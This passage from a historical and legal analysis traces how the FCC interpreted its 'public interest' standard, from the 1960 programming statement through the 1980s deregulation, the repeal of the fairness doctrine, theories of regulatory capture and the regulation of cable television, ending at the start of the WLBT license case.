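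The FCC won both cases. The Court found its position consistent with the public interest in 1969, when the agency wanted to make a station give a particular person airtime, and again in 1973, when the agency did not. The statute's wording would probably also have supported a limited right to buy airtime. The Court left Congress and the FCC free to create such a right, but would not impose it.

### Asking the community

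The FCC returned to programs in general in 1960, after the public learned that television producers had rigged quiz shows and that disc jockeys had taken payments to play records. Its programming statement that July listed fourteen elements "usually necessary to meet the public interest":

- opportunity for local self-expression
- the development and use of local talent
- programs for children
- religious programs
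- educational programs
- public affairs programs
- editorials by licensees
- political broadcasts
- agricultural programs
- news
- weather and market reports
- sports
- service to minority groups
- entertainment

This covers nearly everything a station might broadcast, and the FCC said it was not a "rigid mold". The FCC also dropped the Blue Book's preference for unsponsored programs, having decided that sponsorship could encourage stations to carry public affairs. No change in the statute explains this. The FCC now wrote that the First Amendment prohibited government interference even when it was "asserted in aid of free speech". That is hard to reconcile with the fairness doctrine, which the FCC kept.

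The statement added a duty to find out what the community needed, which the FCC called ascertainment. A station had to survey the public, consult local leaders and explain how its programs would address those needs. This let the FCC avoid defining good programming itself. The commissioners then took more than four years to agree on application forms for collecting this information.

Broadcasters and their lawyers didn't know what the FCC meant by "needs," and the Federal Communications Bar Association asked for an explanation. Some stations had reported that their communities needed more country and western music. In a 1971 primer, the FCC explained that "needs" meant problems with things like schools, roads and welfare programs. Applicants had to work out the racial, ethnic and economic makeup of their area, interview its leaders, survey the general public, list every problem they heard,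 and propose programs on the ones they chose to address. Krasnow and Goodman count nineteen categories of leaders, from agriculture to religion. Stations that reported their costs to the FCC spent an average of $3,411 a year on this work, and some spent as much as $20,000.

In the primer, the FCC asked stations to devote a "significant" proportion of their programming to these problems. A 1976 revision left out this vague minimum.

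### Percentages for the staff

In the late 1960s, FCC commissioners Kenneth Cox and Nicholas Johnson objected to stations that proposed less than 5 percent news, 1 percent public affairs, or 5 percent public affairs and other informational programs. When 265 stations in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee came up for renewal in 1967, Cox and Johnson counted 39 that planned less than 1 percent public affairs. They wanted the FCC to ask these stations for an explanation, not to close them all. Commissioner Lee Loevinger opposed them because he thought such figures would let officials impose their own tastes, and that poor programs were a "small price to pay" for freedom.

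Cox and Johnson lost every vote, but in 1973 the FCC adopted percentages in an order about office procedure. The chief of its Broadcast Bureau already granted most renewals on the commissioners' behalf. The order listed the applications he could no longer grant on his own, including those from television stations proposing less than 10 percent news, public affairs and other non-entertainment programs combined. For some radio stations the threshold was as low as 6 percent. In 1976 the FCC added two more thresholds for television, 5 percent local programming and 5 percent news and public affairs combined, all counted between 6 a.m. and midnight. It also required the staff to refer an application to the commissioners if the station had fallen short of its promises by 15 percent in one category, or 20 percent overall, unless the station had an adequate explanation.

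A station below these lines had not broken any rule, but the FCC would write to ask how it meant to serve its community, often twice. Many stations raised their figures in response. This process led to a hearing only once in the 1970s. WQAL-FM in Cleveland had proposed 0.6 percent public affairs and 2.3 percent news, and it did not amend its application after either letter. Once the FCC ordered a hearing, the station promised 1.2 percent public affairs and 5.59 percent news, and agreed to move its public affairs program from before dawn to more reasonable hours. It received a one-year renewal.

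### How often stations lost their licenses

Former FCC staff and other observers could not remember the agency refusing any license renewal between 1960 and 1973 mainly because a station neglected public issues. In 1970, a radio station in Duluth told the FCC that it was dropping all its public affairs programs. The FCC threatened a hearing but renewed the license after the station promised to do better.

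After a court gave viewers a right to contest renewals, petitions against stations rose from 2 in fiscal year 1969 to 94 in 1975. No petition based on programming led to a hearing before 1974. Between 1974 and 1976, the FCC ordered hearings on at least six stations' applications largely because of their public affairs programming. Two of these stations eventually lost their licenses and two received short-term renewals. The table compares some of the outcomes Chamberlin reports.

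| Station | Public affairs promised | Public affairs broadcast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSWG, Greenwood, Mississippi | 5.1% | 0.9% | Lost license (1977) |
| KDIG, San Diego | 1.1% | None for most of the term | Lost license (1980) |
| WJAM, Marion, Alabama | 8.23% | 2.34% by its own count | Full renewal (1976) |
| WHAM, Rochester, New York | 4 hours a week | 1 hour | One-year renewal (1979) |
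| The station in *Patrick Henry* | 2¼ hours a week | ½ hour | Renewal without a hearing (1976) |

These results seem to have depended on the owners' honesty rather than the size of the shortfall. The FCC didn't think that any of WJAM's 2.34 percent was really public affairs, and WSWG had counted the "Miss Hospitality Pageant". But the FCC concluded that the owners of WSWG and KDIG had never intended to keep their promises, whereas a judge at the FCC found that WJAM had tried in good faith to follow what he called a "gallimaufry of imprecise definitions". Stations had risked closure for lying to the FCC since at least 1946, when the Supreme Court let it close WOKO in Albany, New York, for concealing who owned part of its stock.

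Three other stations or station groups lost renewals in the 1970s partly over programming. They included Alabama's educational television network, which had neglected Black viewers, and Brandywine-Main Line Radio in Pennsylvania. The FCC relied partly on the fairness doctrine in the Brandywine case, but the appeals court upheld the decision on other grounds. Even counting these, refusals were very rare. The industry had almost 10,000 stations by the early 1980s, and most had been applying for renewal every three years.

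### Whether the duties made the standard predictable

A broadcaster in 1976 knew much more about what the FCC expected than one in 1928 had known about its predecessor's expectations. He knew which leaders to interview, what records to keep and which percentages would spare his application a review by the commissioners. Most stations met the thresholds. Commissioner Robert Wells had predicted this in 1971, saying that nobody with a television station worth millions would risk falling below a numerical floor. Some of the groups that filed petitions also settled their grievances directly with stations. One explanation for why the FCC refused few renewals, then, is that stations did what it wanted.

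Chamberlin thinks the system was erratic and achieved little. The thresholds were low enough that many stations may have met them without changing anything, and news counted toward them, though stations often carried it for commercial reasons. From 1965 to 1976 the FCC averaged two inquiries, changes or explanations a year on public issues programming, and it never reviewed the policies together. It didn't explain how "public affairs", "public issues" and "community problems" were related. In 1973 its chairman, Dean Burch, said of its renewal policies, "You couldn't tell me. I couldn't tell you". By 1979 the average television station gave 4.5 percent of its time to public affairs, and only 1.8 percent to locally produced public affairs programs.

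The airtime figures are the weaker part of this criticism. Comparable data on public affairs begin only in the mid-1960s. Non-entertainment programming as a whole grew in the 1970s, but nobody has been able to separate the reasons, and nobody can know what stations would have broadcast without the rules. The evidence of erratic enforcement is much stronger. A station could predict fairly well whether it would get a letter, because that depended on a number, and it could expect to keep its license if it was honest. But viewer groups who thought a station was serving them badly had almost no way to know what they would have to prove, since the FCC kept telling them it had no percentage test.

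In 1971 the FCC proposed giving a television station an advantage over a rival applicant if its programming reached certain levels, including 10 to 15 percent local programs and 3 to 5 percent public affairs. It rejected the idea in 1977, partly because it expected stations to increase such programs artificially and rivals to argue over the exact percentages. Charles Ferris, who became chairman later that year, had less interest in regulating programs, and by 1980 the staff was preparing to remove many of these duties from radio.

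## The 1980s reversal: the same words, the opposite policy

On January 14, 1981, six days before Ronald Reagan became president, the FCC freed commercial radio from most of the programming duties it had imposed since 1946. The proceeding had begun in 1979 under Ferris, and Reagan's appointees later took the reversal much further. Congress had not changed the phrase "public interest, convenience, and necessity." Early in the Reagan years, the FCC asked Congress to delete "convenience" and "necessity" from the broadcasting provisions as superfluous, but Krasnow and Goodman report that Congress left them in.

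### The radio order

The FCC dropped four requirements. Its staff no longer had to refer to the commissioners any AM station that planned less than 8 percent non-entertainment programming, any FM station that planned less than 6 percent, or any station that planned more than about 18 minutes of advertising an hour. Stations no longer had to conduct formal surveys and interviews about their communities' problems or keep program logs, which recorded the type, source and time of everything they aired.

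The main evidence was that radio had changed. In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1983), the D.C. Circuit (the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to the FCC) noted that the country had 583 AM stations and no FM stations in 1934, and 4,547 AM and 4,107 FM stations in 1979. Television had become the main source of entertainment, and radio stations had specialized to survive. In 1979, 118 of them broadcast only news and 416 had some regular programming for Black listeners. A station that ignores farmers may leave them with almost nothing in a town with two stations, but in a city with thirty, another station will probably serve them. The FCC therefore let each station concentrate on its own audience's concerns if other stations were serving everyone else, whereas in 1929 the FRC had expected a single station to meet the needs of "all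 substantial groups".

The FCC also had figures on the burden of its rules. Ascertainment took up the agency's resources as well as the stations', and an index of the FCC's cases on the subject ran to nearly 60 pages. The General Accounting Office estimated that logs took the industry more than 18 million hours a year. The evidence on advertising was more ambiguous. Most stations carried far less than the guidelines allowed, and the FCC concluded that they held back for fear of losing listeners. An advocacy group replied that the guidelines might have been too generous to have any effect.

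The FCC received more than 20,000 comments, most of them against deregulation. It had first preferred to leave non-entertainment programming entirely to the market, but it backed away, partly because this might violate the Communications Act, which requires a public interest finding for each station. Every station kept a "bedrock obligation" to cover issues that concerned its community, but the FCC no longer specified how much.

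### What the courts let the FCC do

Ten weeks after the radio order, the Supreme Court decided whether the FCC could rely on the market at all. The dispute was over entertainment formats, such as classical music or progressive rock. Since 1970 the D.C. Circuit had required the FCC to hold a hearing in some cases where a station's new owner planned to drop a format that nobody else in the area offered. Listeners had to object in significant numbers, and the format had to be financially viable. The FCC refused, saying in a 1976 policy statement that it would leave formats to competition. The D.C. Circuit held that this policy violated the Act.

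In *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. The FCC had argued that it was badly placed to classify formats. The D.C. Circuit had already suggested that nineteenth- and twentieth-century classical music might count as two different formats. The FCC also expected that when one station abandoned a format, others would often change theirs to pick up its listeners, and that owners would experiment less if they had to go through a hearing to drop an experiment. Justice White, who had written *Red Lion*, found this explanation reasonable. The FCC was predicting how stations and listeners would behave, and it did not need complete factual proof to do so.

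Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because the FCC had left listeners no way to show that the market had failed in their city, though he did not object to a general policy of trusting the market. He argued that the Act required a judgment on each license, and that in *NBC* the Court had relied on the FCC's promise to hear requests for exceptions. White replied that the Court had never required such a "safety valve." Marshall described *NBC*'s emphasis more accurately, but the majority left the FCC free to stop considering whether the market had failed in a particular city.

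The D.C. Circuit applied *WNCN* when it reviewed the radio order in 1983. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that an abrupt change of policy was a "danger signal". An agency had to acknowledge the change, explain it and consider the obvious alternatives. He found the FCC's explanation for no longer looking at categories such as religious and educational programs "somewhat conclusory" but good enough. The court upheld three of the four repeals.

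The court sent the decision on logs back to the FCC. The FCC had reasoned that logs were useless without the percentages they helped to enforce, but it had never considered redesigning them to record community issues. It planned to rely instead on a yearly list of five to ten issues with examples of programs about them, which a station could fill in after doing very little. The FCC was also shortening its renewal form to the size of a postcard. That left it dependent on members of the public to point out bad stations, and they needed the logs to do so. Wright added that an agency could not base a policy on predictions while destroying the means of checking them. The FCC lost in the same court again in 1985 before it settled on a quarterly list of the programs that had given local issues their most significant treatment.

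### Fowler and Brenner's argument

Mark Fowler, a communications lawyer appointed by Reagan, became FCC chairman in May 1981. In a speech that September, he called the idea of broadcasters as public trustees "paternalism", "nannyism" and "Big Brother". He and his legal assistant, Daniel Brenner, made the full case the next year in a law review article, *A Marketplace Approach to Broadcast Regulation*.

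Fowler and Brenner began with the justification for treating stations as trustees, which was that frequencies are scarce. They answered that land, labor and oil are scarce too, and the country lets buyers and sellers allocate them. New technology was also giving people more to watch and hear. Since scarcity did not set broadcasting apart, they saw no reason to give broadcasters less First Amendment freedom than newspapers.

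Fowler and Brenner argued that broadcasters were better placed than FCC commissioners to decide what serves the public. Broadcasters depend on attracting audiences, so they have a strong reason to find out what people want, and they learn quickly when they are wrong. Commissioners, they argued, have neither the information nor the incentive. They concluded that the FCC should stop listing kinds of programs and defer to broadcasters' judgment about their audiences: "The public's interest, then, defines the public interest." They allowed that the market might supply too little of some programs, and suggested that broadcasters could pay a fee for their frequencies to support public broadcasting.

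This is a real interpretation of the phrase, and it is attractive because it takes the public's choices seriously. But it depends on broadcasters responding accurately to what audiences want. In 1982 advertisers paid for radio, not listeners, and the D.C. Circuit had pointed out in the format cases that stations therefore tend to serve people with money to spend. A listener who loved the only opera station in town also couldn't outbid ten who mildly preferred pop. White accepted in *WNCN* that the market would never match programs to preferences perfectly, and the FCC answered that officials would do no better.

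Sophos (1990) objects on different grounds in *The Public Interest, Convenience, or Necessity*, arguing that the standard had always covered what people ought to hear as well as what they want to hear, because voters need information to govern themselves. Someone who watches comedies every evening may still want a local station to report on the school board, and may benefit from the reporting even without watching it. Ratings measure what that person watches, but not the wish for local reporting. Still, anyone who relies on this argument has to say who decides what people ought to hear, and the FCC's record before 1980 was not encouraging.

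### Television and children

In 1984 the FCC gave commercial television much the same freedom as radio. It dropped the percentages it had adopted in 1973 and 1976, along with formal ascertainment, program logs and the limits on advertising. Congress had lengthened license terms from three years to five for television and seven for radio.

The FCC had more trouble removing its limits on advertising to children. Since 1974 it had based its policy on the view that the market served children badly because young children don't fully understand advertising. Its 1984 order removed the limits without explaining why that view had been wrong, and the D.C. Circuit sent this part of the order back to the FCC in 1987. Congress then set limits that the FCC could not repeal by changing its view of the public interest. The Children's Television Act of 1990 capped advertising during children's programs at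 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays.

### The end of the fairness doctrine

The case that ended the fairness doctrine began in the summer of 1982, when WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear power plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that the station had not aired opposing views. In 1984 the FCC agreed and gave the station's owner, Meredith Corporation, 20 days to say how it would comply. Meredith answered that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

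Before it replied, the FCC finished a general inquiry. Its 1985 report, published in the agency's official reports as *Fairness Doctrine* (1986), quoted the Supreme Court's statement that agencies "do not establish rules of conduct to last forever". The FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine now harmed the public interest, but kept enforcing it because it thought that Congress might have made the doctrine mandatory in 1959 and that only courts should rule on the constitutional question.

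The D.C. Circuit removed both obstacles. In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (*TRAC*, 1986), it held that the 1959 amendment had accepted the FCC's power to impose the doctrine but did not require the FCC to do so. This is hard to reconcile with *Red Lion*, where the Supreme Court had said the amendment made it "very plain" that the public interest included a duty to air both sides. Then, in *Meredith Corp. v. FCC* (January 1987), the court told the FCC that it had to answer Meredith's constitutional objection to the agency's own policy, unless it first dropped the doctrine as contrary to the public interest.

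Congress passed a bill to write the fairness doctrine into the Communications Act, 59 to 31 in the Senate and 302 to 102 in the House. Reagan vetoed it in June 1987, and Congress did not override the veto. On August 4 the FCC voted 4 to 0 to abolish the doctrine, ruling that it violated the First Amendment and therefore did not serve the public interest.

In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to drop the fairness doctrine. The court did not rule on the constitutional question because it was satisfied that the FCC would have dropped the doctrine on policy grounds alone. The FCC's main policy findings were that there were many more stations than before and that the doctrine discouraged them from covering controversy. A station that aired more than the minimum on disputed subjects ran a greater risk of complaints,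 legal bills, demands for free airtime and, at worst, the loss of its license.

The first finding was solid. The second was plausible, but much of its evidence came from broadcasters who wanted the doctrine gone, and stations had hardly ever lost a license over fairness. News and talk spread quickly on AM radio after 1987, which fits the FCC's reasoning. But music listeners had been leaving AM for FM for years, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. More talk also doesn't mean that any one station's listeners hear both sides. The court deferred to the agency and expected the dispute to continue after the repeal, because both camps were trying to measure "the immeasurable".

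The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990. The rules on personal attacks and political endorsements lasted until 2000. Magarian (2012) notes that the rules giving political candidates access to airtime remain in force.

### License renewal after 1996

Congress finally changed the statute in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, though it kept the old phrase. Licenses can now last eight years. The FCC must renew one if the station has served the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" and its owner has committed no serious violations and no pattern of smaller ones. The FCC may not ask whether someone else would serve the public better, and it can consider other applicants only after refusing renewal.

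This ended the comparison between stations and rival applicants that the FRC had thought essential in 1928. An owner who follows the rules can now be nearly certain of renewal. The first condition still requires a judgment about the public interest, but by then the FCC had dropped most of the measures it had used to make it. Brotman adds that in recent years the renewal application has required very little information about the public interest.

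### What a change of policy needs

In his 1983 opinion, Wright treated a reversal as a reason for judges to review an agency's decision more closely. The Supreme Court was less demanding in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). For years the FCC had generally not punished stations for a single, unplanned swear word. It changed that policy in 2004, then found that Fox had broken the indecency rules by broadcasting live remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at two awards shows.

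The Court held, five to four, that a new policy does not need a better justification than a first policy would. The agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, which the statute must permit. The agency must believe the new policy is better, but it does not have to convince judges of that. It must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

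*Fox* concerned a ban on indecent language, but its test also applies to changes in public interest policy. Under that test, the FCC would probably still have lost on advertising to children, because it had contradicted its earlier view of how that market worked. It would probably have won more easily on the categories of programs. When *Fox* returned to the Court in 2012, the justices set aside the FCC's findings against the network because the awards shows had aired before the policy changed and Fox had no fair notice of the change. An agency may therefore reverse its policy, but it can't punish people for having followed the earlier one.

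### Emptied or adapted

Critics think the FCC abandoned the standard while claiming to apply it. Magarian attributes the end of the fairness doctrine partly to officials who had become "fixated" on the idea that the market could solve every problem. Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel who challenged both the radio order and the repeal of the doctrine in court, argued that the doctrine followed directly from the idea of broadcasters as trustees, so the FCC could not repeal the doctrine and still keep the trustee model, as it said it was doing. If a station can meet its public interest duty by airing what its audience will watch, it is difficult to see what the duty adds, since any business would do the same without one.

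Krasnow and Goodman defend the change. They call the standard's breadth and flexibility its "genius" and note that it survived the growth of electronic media from a few AM stations to hundreds of channels. They were not neutral, because Goodman worked for the NAB and Krasnow had represented it in the challenge to the radio order. But the FCC had reversed itself before. Next TV's *Public Interest vs. Media Abundance*, an opinion piece in favor of Fowler's approach, cites the agency's changing views on editorials by station owners. In a later commentary, *Why the Print Model for Broadcasting Works*, Fowler challenged critics to name one controversial issue that broadcasters had failed to cover.

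The defense is strongest for radio. Requiring every station to serve everyone makes much less sense with 8,654 stations than with 583, and an agency that ignored the difference would have served the public badly. The defense is weaker for Fowler and Brenner's main argument, because if scarcity is a condition of all goods, that was already true in 1927, and the FRC should have left programs to the market from the start. That is a disagreement with the earlier commissioners about what government is for, which no count of stations could settle. Chamberlin's finding that the old rules on public issues had achieved little is a problem for the critics, because if he was right, repealing them cannot have harmed the public very much.

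### What the phrase still ruled out

Judge E. Barrett Prettyman of the D.C. Circuit recognized this problem in 1956, when he wrote, in a passage Krasnow and Goodman quote, that "diametrically opposite schools of thought" about the public welfare may both be rational, as with free trade and protective tariffs. Courts later found the fairness doctrine consistent with the public interest in 1969 and its abolition consistent with it in 1989, so the phrase permitted opposite policies even on the largest questions of broadcasting.

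The "public interest" standard did have limits, but they came from other legal text. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes, so the agency regulating gas and electricity could not use the phrase to take on employment discrimination in general. Brotman points out that the FCC cannot give stations their frequencies as property, because a specific clause of the Communications Act treats a license as temporary permission. The FCC also lost in court when it failed to give the explanations that the Administrative Procedure Act requires. A drafter who borrowed only the words "public interest" would get none of these limits.

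The broadcasting standard therefore gives little support to the claim that an open-ended mandate commits anyone to a particular policy. Its long life is also weak evidence for that claim, since there is little reason to replace a phrase that fits opposite policies. The standard is better evidence that policy depends heavily on who interprets the mandate. In 1987, large majorities in both houses of Congress wanted the public interest to include the fairness doctrine. Four commissioners and a president disagreed, and because the text already allowed their reading, Congress would have needed two-thirds of each house to overrule them.

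## Whether the standard served the industry: cable television and the capture critique

Broadcasters had more reason than anyone to influence how the FCC read "public interest", because their licenses depended on it. Many economists and political scientists have concluded that broadcasters succeeded, and that the standard mostly protected the stations it was supposed to regulate. Much of their evidence comes from the FCC's treatment of cable television between 1962 and 1980.

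### Theories of capture

Congress took its licensing phrase from railroad law, and railroad regulation also supplied the classic example of an agency that came to depend on the companies it regulated. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) traces how this happened at the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Farmers and commercial shippers pushed for the ICC in 1887 because railroads were overcharging them, and they supported it against the railroads for about thirty years. By the end of the First World War the ICC had stopped the worst abuses, so shippers paid less attention to it, and farmers lost political power as more people moved to cities. The ICC still needed allies to defend its budget and powers, so it turned to the railroads, which had decided to live with regulation and later praised the agency warmly to Congress. In the 1890s, Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, had already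 expected the commission to shield the railroads from public anger and hostile laws.

Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, generalized this kind of history into a life cycle in which a commission starts out vigorous, loses the public's attention, and in old age mainly protects the companies it regulates.

Huntington and Bernstein both assumed that an agency begins by serving the public. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start. An industry could ask the government for cash, but new companies would then enter to share it, so keeping rivals out is often worth more. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938. Industries also want the government to hold back substitutes for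 their products, as butter producers do with margarine.

Consumers have the numbers to outvote any industry, but most know little about the subject and are not organized, while a small group of producers can lobby, fund campaigns and offer officials jobs later, according to ProMarket's (2021) account of Stigler's argument. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now widely associated with him. He did write that regulation serves the industry "as a rule", which another ProMarket essay calls an overclaim. His own article mentions exceptions, such as television channels that went to many small communities where they earned the industry less than they could have elsewhere.

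### Whether the 1927 Act was a bargain

The economist Ronald Coase had made a different complaint about broadcasting in 1959. He wrote that the phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" "lacks any definite meaning" (quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation), and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) summarizes his alternative. If one person plants wheat on a field and another parks cars on it, they interfere with each other, as broadcasters on the same frequency do. The law prevents this by giving someone exclusive rights to the land, and the government could have created and sold similar rights to frequencies. Coase thought lawmakers had simply misunderstood the economics.

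Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, replied that they had understood it very well. In November 1926 an Illinois judge protected the Chicago station WGN from a newer station on a nearby frequency, because WGN had been there first and spent money building an audience. The trade press welcomed the ruling, and other stations quickly brought similar claims. Three months later Congress passed the Radio Act, which made applicants give up any such rights. Hazlett sees the Act as a trade in which the established stations accepted public interest obligations in return for protection from newcomers, and politicians got some control over a powerful new medium.

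Hazlett's evidence about what the stations wanted is strong. At a 1925 conference, the NAB asked Congress to base licensing on "convenience and necessity, combined with fitness and ability to serve", with due consideration for existing stations. The industry had proposed something very close to the Act's phrase more than a year before Congress adopted it, regardless of Senator Dill's later account of its origin. Broadcasters at the conference also voted down a plan to widen the radio band, which would have made room for more stations. In April 1927 the new FRC also refused to widen it, saying that this would inconvenience listeners. The industry similarly argued that people would have to buy new radios, but Hazlett answers that anyone happy with the old band could have kept an old radio.

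The evidence about why Congress agreed is weaker. Moss and Fein accept that broadcasters sought advantages for themselves, but they also find, throughout the legislative record, a fear among lawmakers that a few owners would control political debate. A market in frequencies could have prevented interference and still left most frequencies with the richest buyers. Moss and Fein think this fear explains why Congress treated radio differently from newspapers, where nobody saw an obvious limit on the number of voices. Lawmakers may have used the fear to disguise their self-interest, but the record is also consistent with many of them being sincere and the established stations gaining anyway.

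The stations certainly gained. Hazlett used another economist's figures to estimate what television stations would have paid for their frequencies in 1975. In 1985 dollars, the total was about $847 million a year for 492 stations on the VHF channels, which gave most viewers a better picture, or roughly $1.7 million per station. For 177 stations on the UHF channels, it was only $11 million, or roughly $63,000 per station. Hazlett points out in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that when Congress finally let the FCC auction licenses in 1993, it left out radio and television.

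If Hazlett is right, Bernstein's life cycle doesn't fit broadcasting, because the FRC favored established stations within weeks of its creation.

### Why an undefined goal might help an industry

If a statute requires equal airtime for rival candidates, anyone can show that an agency is ignoring it by timing the broadcasts. To show that an agency has departed from the "public interest", an outsider must first persuade people that one meaning of the phrase is right. Krasnow and Goodman quote a critic's charge that the phrase offers the FCC "neither guidance nor constraint".

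Agencies also work out what an open-ended mandate means in long proceedings that few outsiders attend. A company with a television station worth millions will hire lawyers to take part, but a viewer who would like one more channel won't. Companies can also usually find some real public benefit in what they want. Protecting a local station from competition may help its owner and also preserve the only local news in town, and an agency can honestly believe it is acting to preserve the news.

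The same vagueness can help an agency resist an industry. The FCC used "public interest" to impose the network rules of 1941 over the objections of NBC and CBS, and it might not have been able to do so under a narrower statute. We therefore can't predict from the wording alone who will benefit. Cable is a better test because the FCC had to choose between an established industry and a new one.

### One station in Wyoming

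Cable television began in the 1940s as "community antenna" systems. A company put a tall antenna on a hill, picked up signals too weak for ordinary household antennas, and sent them by wire to homes that paid a monthly fee. By the late 1950s some systems used microwave relays to bring in stations from distant cities. The FCC at first decided that it had no jurisdiction over cable, which counts against the view that it always did what broadcasters wanted.

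The FCC did license the microwave relays that brought distant stations to cable systems. Carter Mountain Transmission Corporation applied for one to serve systems in three Wyoming towns, Riverton, Lander and Thermopolis. KWRB-TV, a family-run station in Riverton, objected. It had lost money every year since it opened in December 1957, although the losses were shrinking, and its owners had apparently not yet paid themselves anything. The FCC's hearing examiner recommended rejecting the objection, but in 1962 the commissioners overruled him and refused the license. They said Carter Mountain could reapply if the cable systems agreed to carry KWRB and not to duplicate its programs.

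The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision in 1963. According to the opinion, reprinted on the legal website Syfert, KWRB's area had 73,966 people, 43,600 of them in the country or in small towns. If the station had closed, about 40,000 people would have had no television, because cable companies could not afford to run wires to the farms. Another 24,393 lived in towns with cable but would have had to start paying for television. The FCC's decision was consistent with *Sanders Brothers* because it relied on this harm to viewers, not on the harm to a competitor.

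On these facts, the decision looks like a reasonable reading of the public interest. It also substantially extended the FCC's reach by letting it impose conditions on cable companies through their suppliers. The FCC had previously held that it could not refuse a microwave license because a customer's cable system might harm a station, and it had asked Congress for power over cable without getting it.

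### Restrictions in the cities

In 1966 the FCC began to regulate cable directly, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld its authority to do so where the rules were "reasonably ancillary" to its other duties. A cable company in any of the 100 largest television markets could no longer bring in a distant station unless it proved at a hearing that this would serve the public interest and not harm local UHF stations. Unlike Riverton's viewers, most people in these markets could already watch several stations, and no one had to show that a particular station would close.

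In *Malrite T. V. of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), the Second Circuit later described the FCC's cable rules as "hostile to the growth of the cable industry". Cable companies were small and mostly rural at the start of the 1970s. Even Nicholas Johnson, who wanted the FCC to demand much more of broadcasters, had helped keep them that way. In a statement in the FCC's 1972 report on cable, a colleague reminded him that he had cast the deciding fourth vote in 1968 to maintain the "freeze".

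The 1972 rules ended the freeze but still limited how many distant stations a cable system could carry. The FCC based them on a compromise the White House had negotiated among broadcasters, cable companies and program producers. In the 50 largest markets, a cable system could offer three network stations and three independent ones, counting local stations. In the next 50 it could offer three and two, and in smaller markets three and one. In major markets where local stations had already filled the quota, it could add two more independents. A local station that had bought exclusive rights to a program could also make the cable company black out that program on distant channels, even if the station never planned to show it.

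Broadcasters had a respectable argument for some protection. They spent billions of dollars on programs, and cable companies retransmitted them without paying the owners. The Supreme Court held in 1968 and 1974 that copyright law allowed this. Having lost in court, broadcasters asked the FCC for protection, and its limits on distant stations and programs partly made up for the missing copyright payments. But the limits also kept many people from watching at all, which a fee paid to the owners would have avoided.

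### Pay television and the end of the rules

The rules on pay cable are harder to defend. Broadcasters feared "siphoning", in which pay channels could outbid free television for popular films and sports. In 1969 the FCC declined to act, saying it had no information that pay cable could reach enough homes to do this. Nine months later it reversed itself without a clear explanation. Under the rules it adopted in 1975, a pay channel could not show most films between three and ten years old, or sports events, such as the World Series, that free television had carried in the previous five years. Films and sports together could fill at most 90 percent of the channel's hours, and it could not run advertisements.

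In *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit threw out these rules for cable. It found that the FCC had exceeded its authority and violated the First Amendment, and that nothing in the record showed siphoning was a real threat. Quoting an earlier case, the court wrote that a rule that is sensible when a problem exists may be "highly capricious if that problem does not exist". It left nearly identical rules in place for subscription channels broadcast over the air, partly because the FCC had based those on a trial run in Hartford, Connecticut.

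The judges also learned that companies on all sides had talked privately to commissioners and staff, even after the public record was supposed to have closed. They ordered the FCC to list these conversations, but still could not tell how much the conversations had influenced the rules. They said the public hearings might have been "a sham and a fiction".

Congress resolved the copyright dispute in 1976 by letting cable companies retransmit programs without permission if they paid royalties under a statutory formula. The FCC then asked whether it still needed its own limits. Its staff published two long reports in 1979, after several statistical and case studies. The FCC concluded that removing the limits would have a negligible effect on stations and leave viewers decidedly better off. It repealed the limits in 1980, with three commissioners dissenting in whole or in part. Broadcasters and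 the major sports leagues challenged the repeal and lost in *Malrite* the next year. Cable systems still had to carry local stations until the D.C. Circuit struck down that rule in 1985.

The old rules most hurt people in cities who would have paid for more channels and the companies that wanted to sell those channels. The FCC said it was protecting UHF stations. Slowing the growth of cable helped those stations in one way but hurt them in another, because many viewers received UHF poorly over the air and cable gave them a picture as good as VHF. The policy probably did more for the network affiliates on VHF than for the weaker UHF stations it was meant to help, since the affiliates had the largest audiences and most of the industry's profits, and so had the most to lose to new channels.

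Stigler's theory explains the restrictions better than it explains their repeal, since broadcasters were still powerful in 1980. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency while voters ignore it, but the agency can recover when voters take an interest. There's little sign that many voters cared about distant signals. The court defeat in 1977, the new copyright law and the economic studies seem more important, since each made it harder for the FCC to keep claiming that the restrictions helped the public.

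### WLBT and the right to object

About 45 percent of the people WLBT served in and around Jackson, Mississippi, were Black. Complaints about the station went back to 1955, when it cut off a network program on race relations and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. In 1964 the United Church of Christ recorded and analyzed a week of its programs. The church then joined two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, in asking the FCC not to renew the station's license.

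The FCC said they had no right to take part. At that time the agency heard formal objections only from parties that would suffer electrical interference or economic harm, which in practice meant other stations. Those competitors could defend the public interest in court, which members of the public could not do. In 1965 the FCC gave WLBT a one-year renewal without a hearing, on conditions that included following the fairness doctrine.

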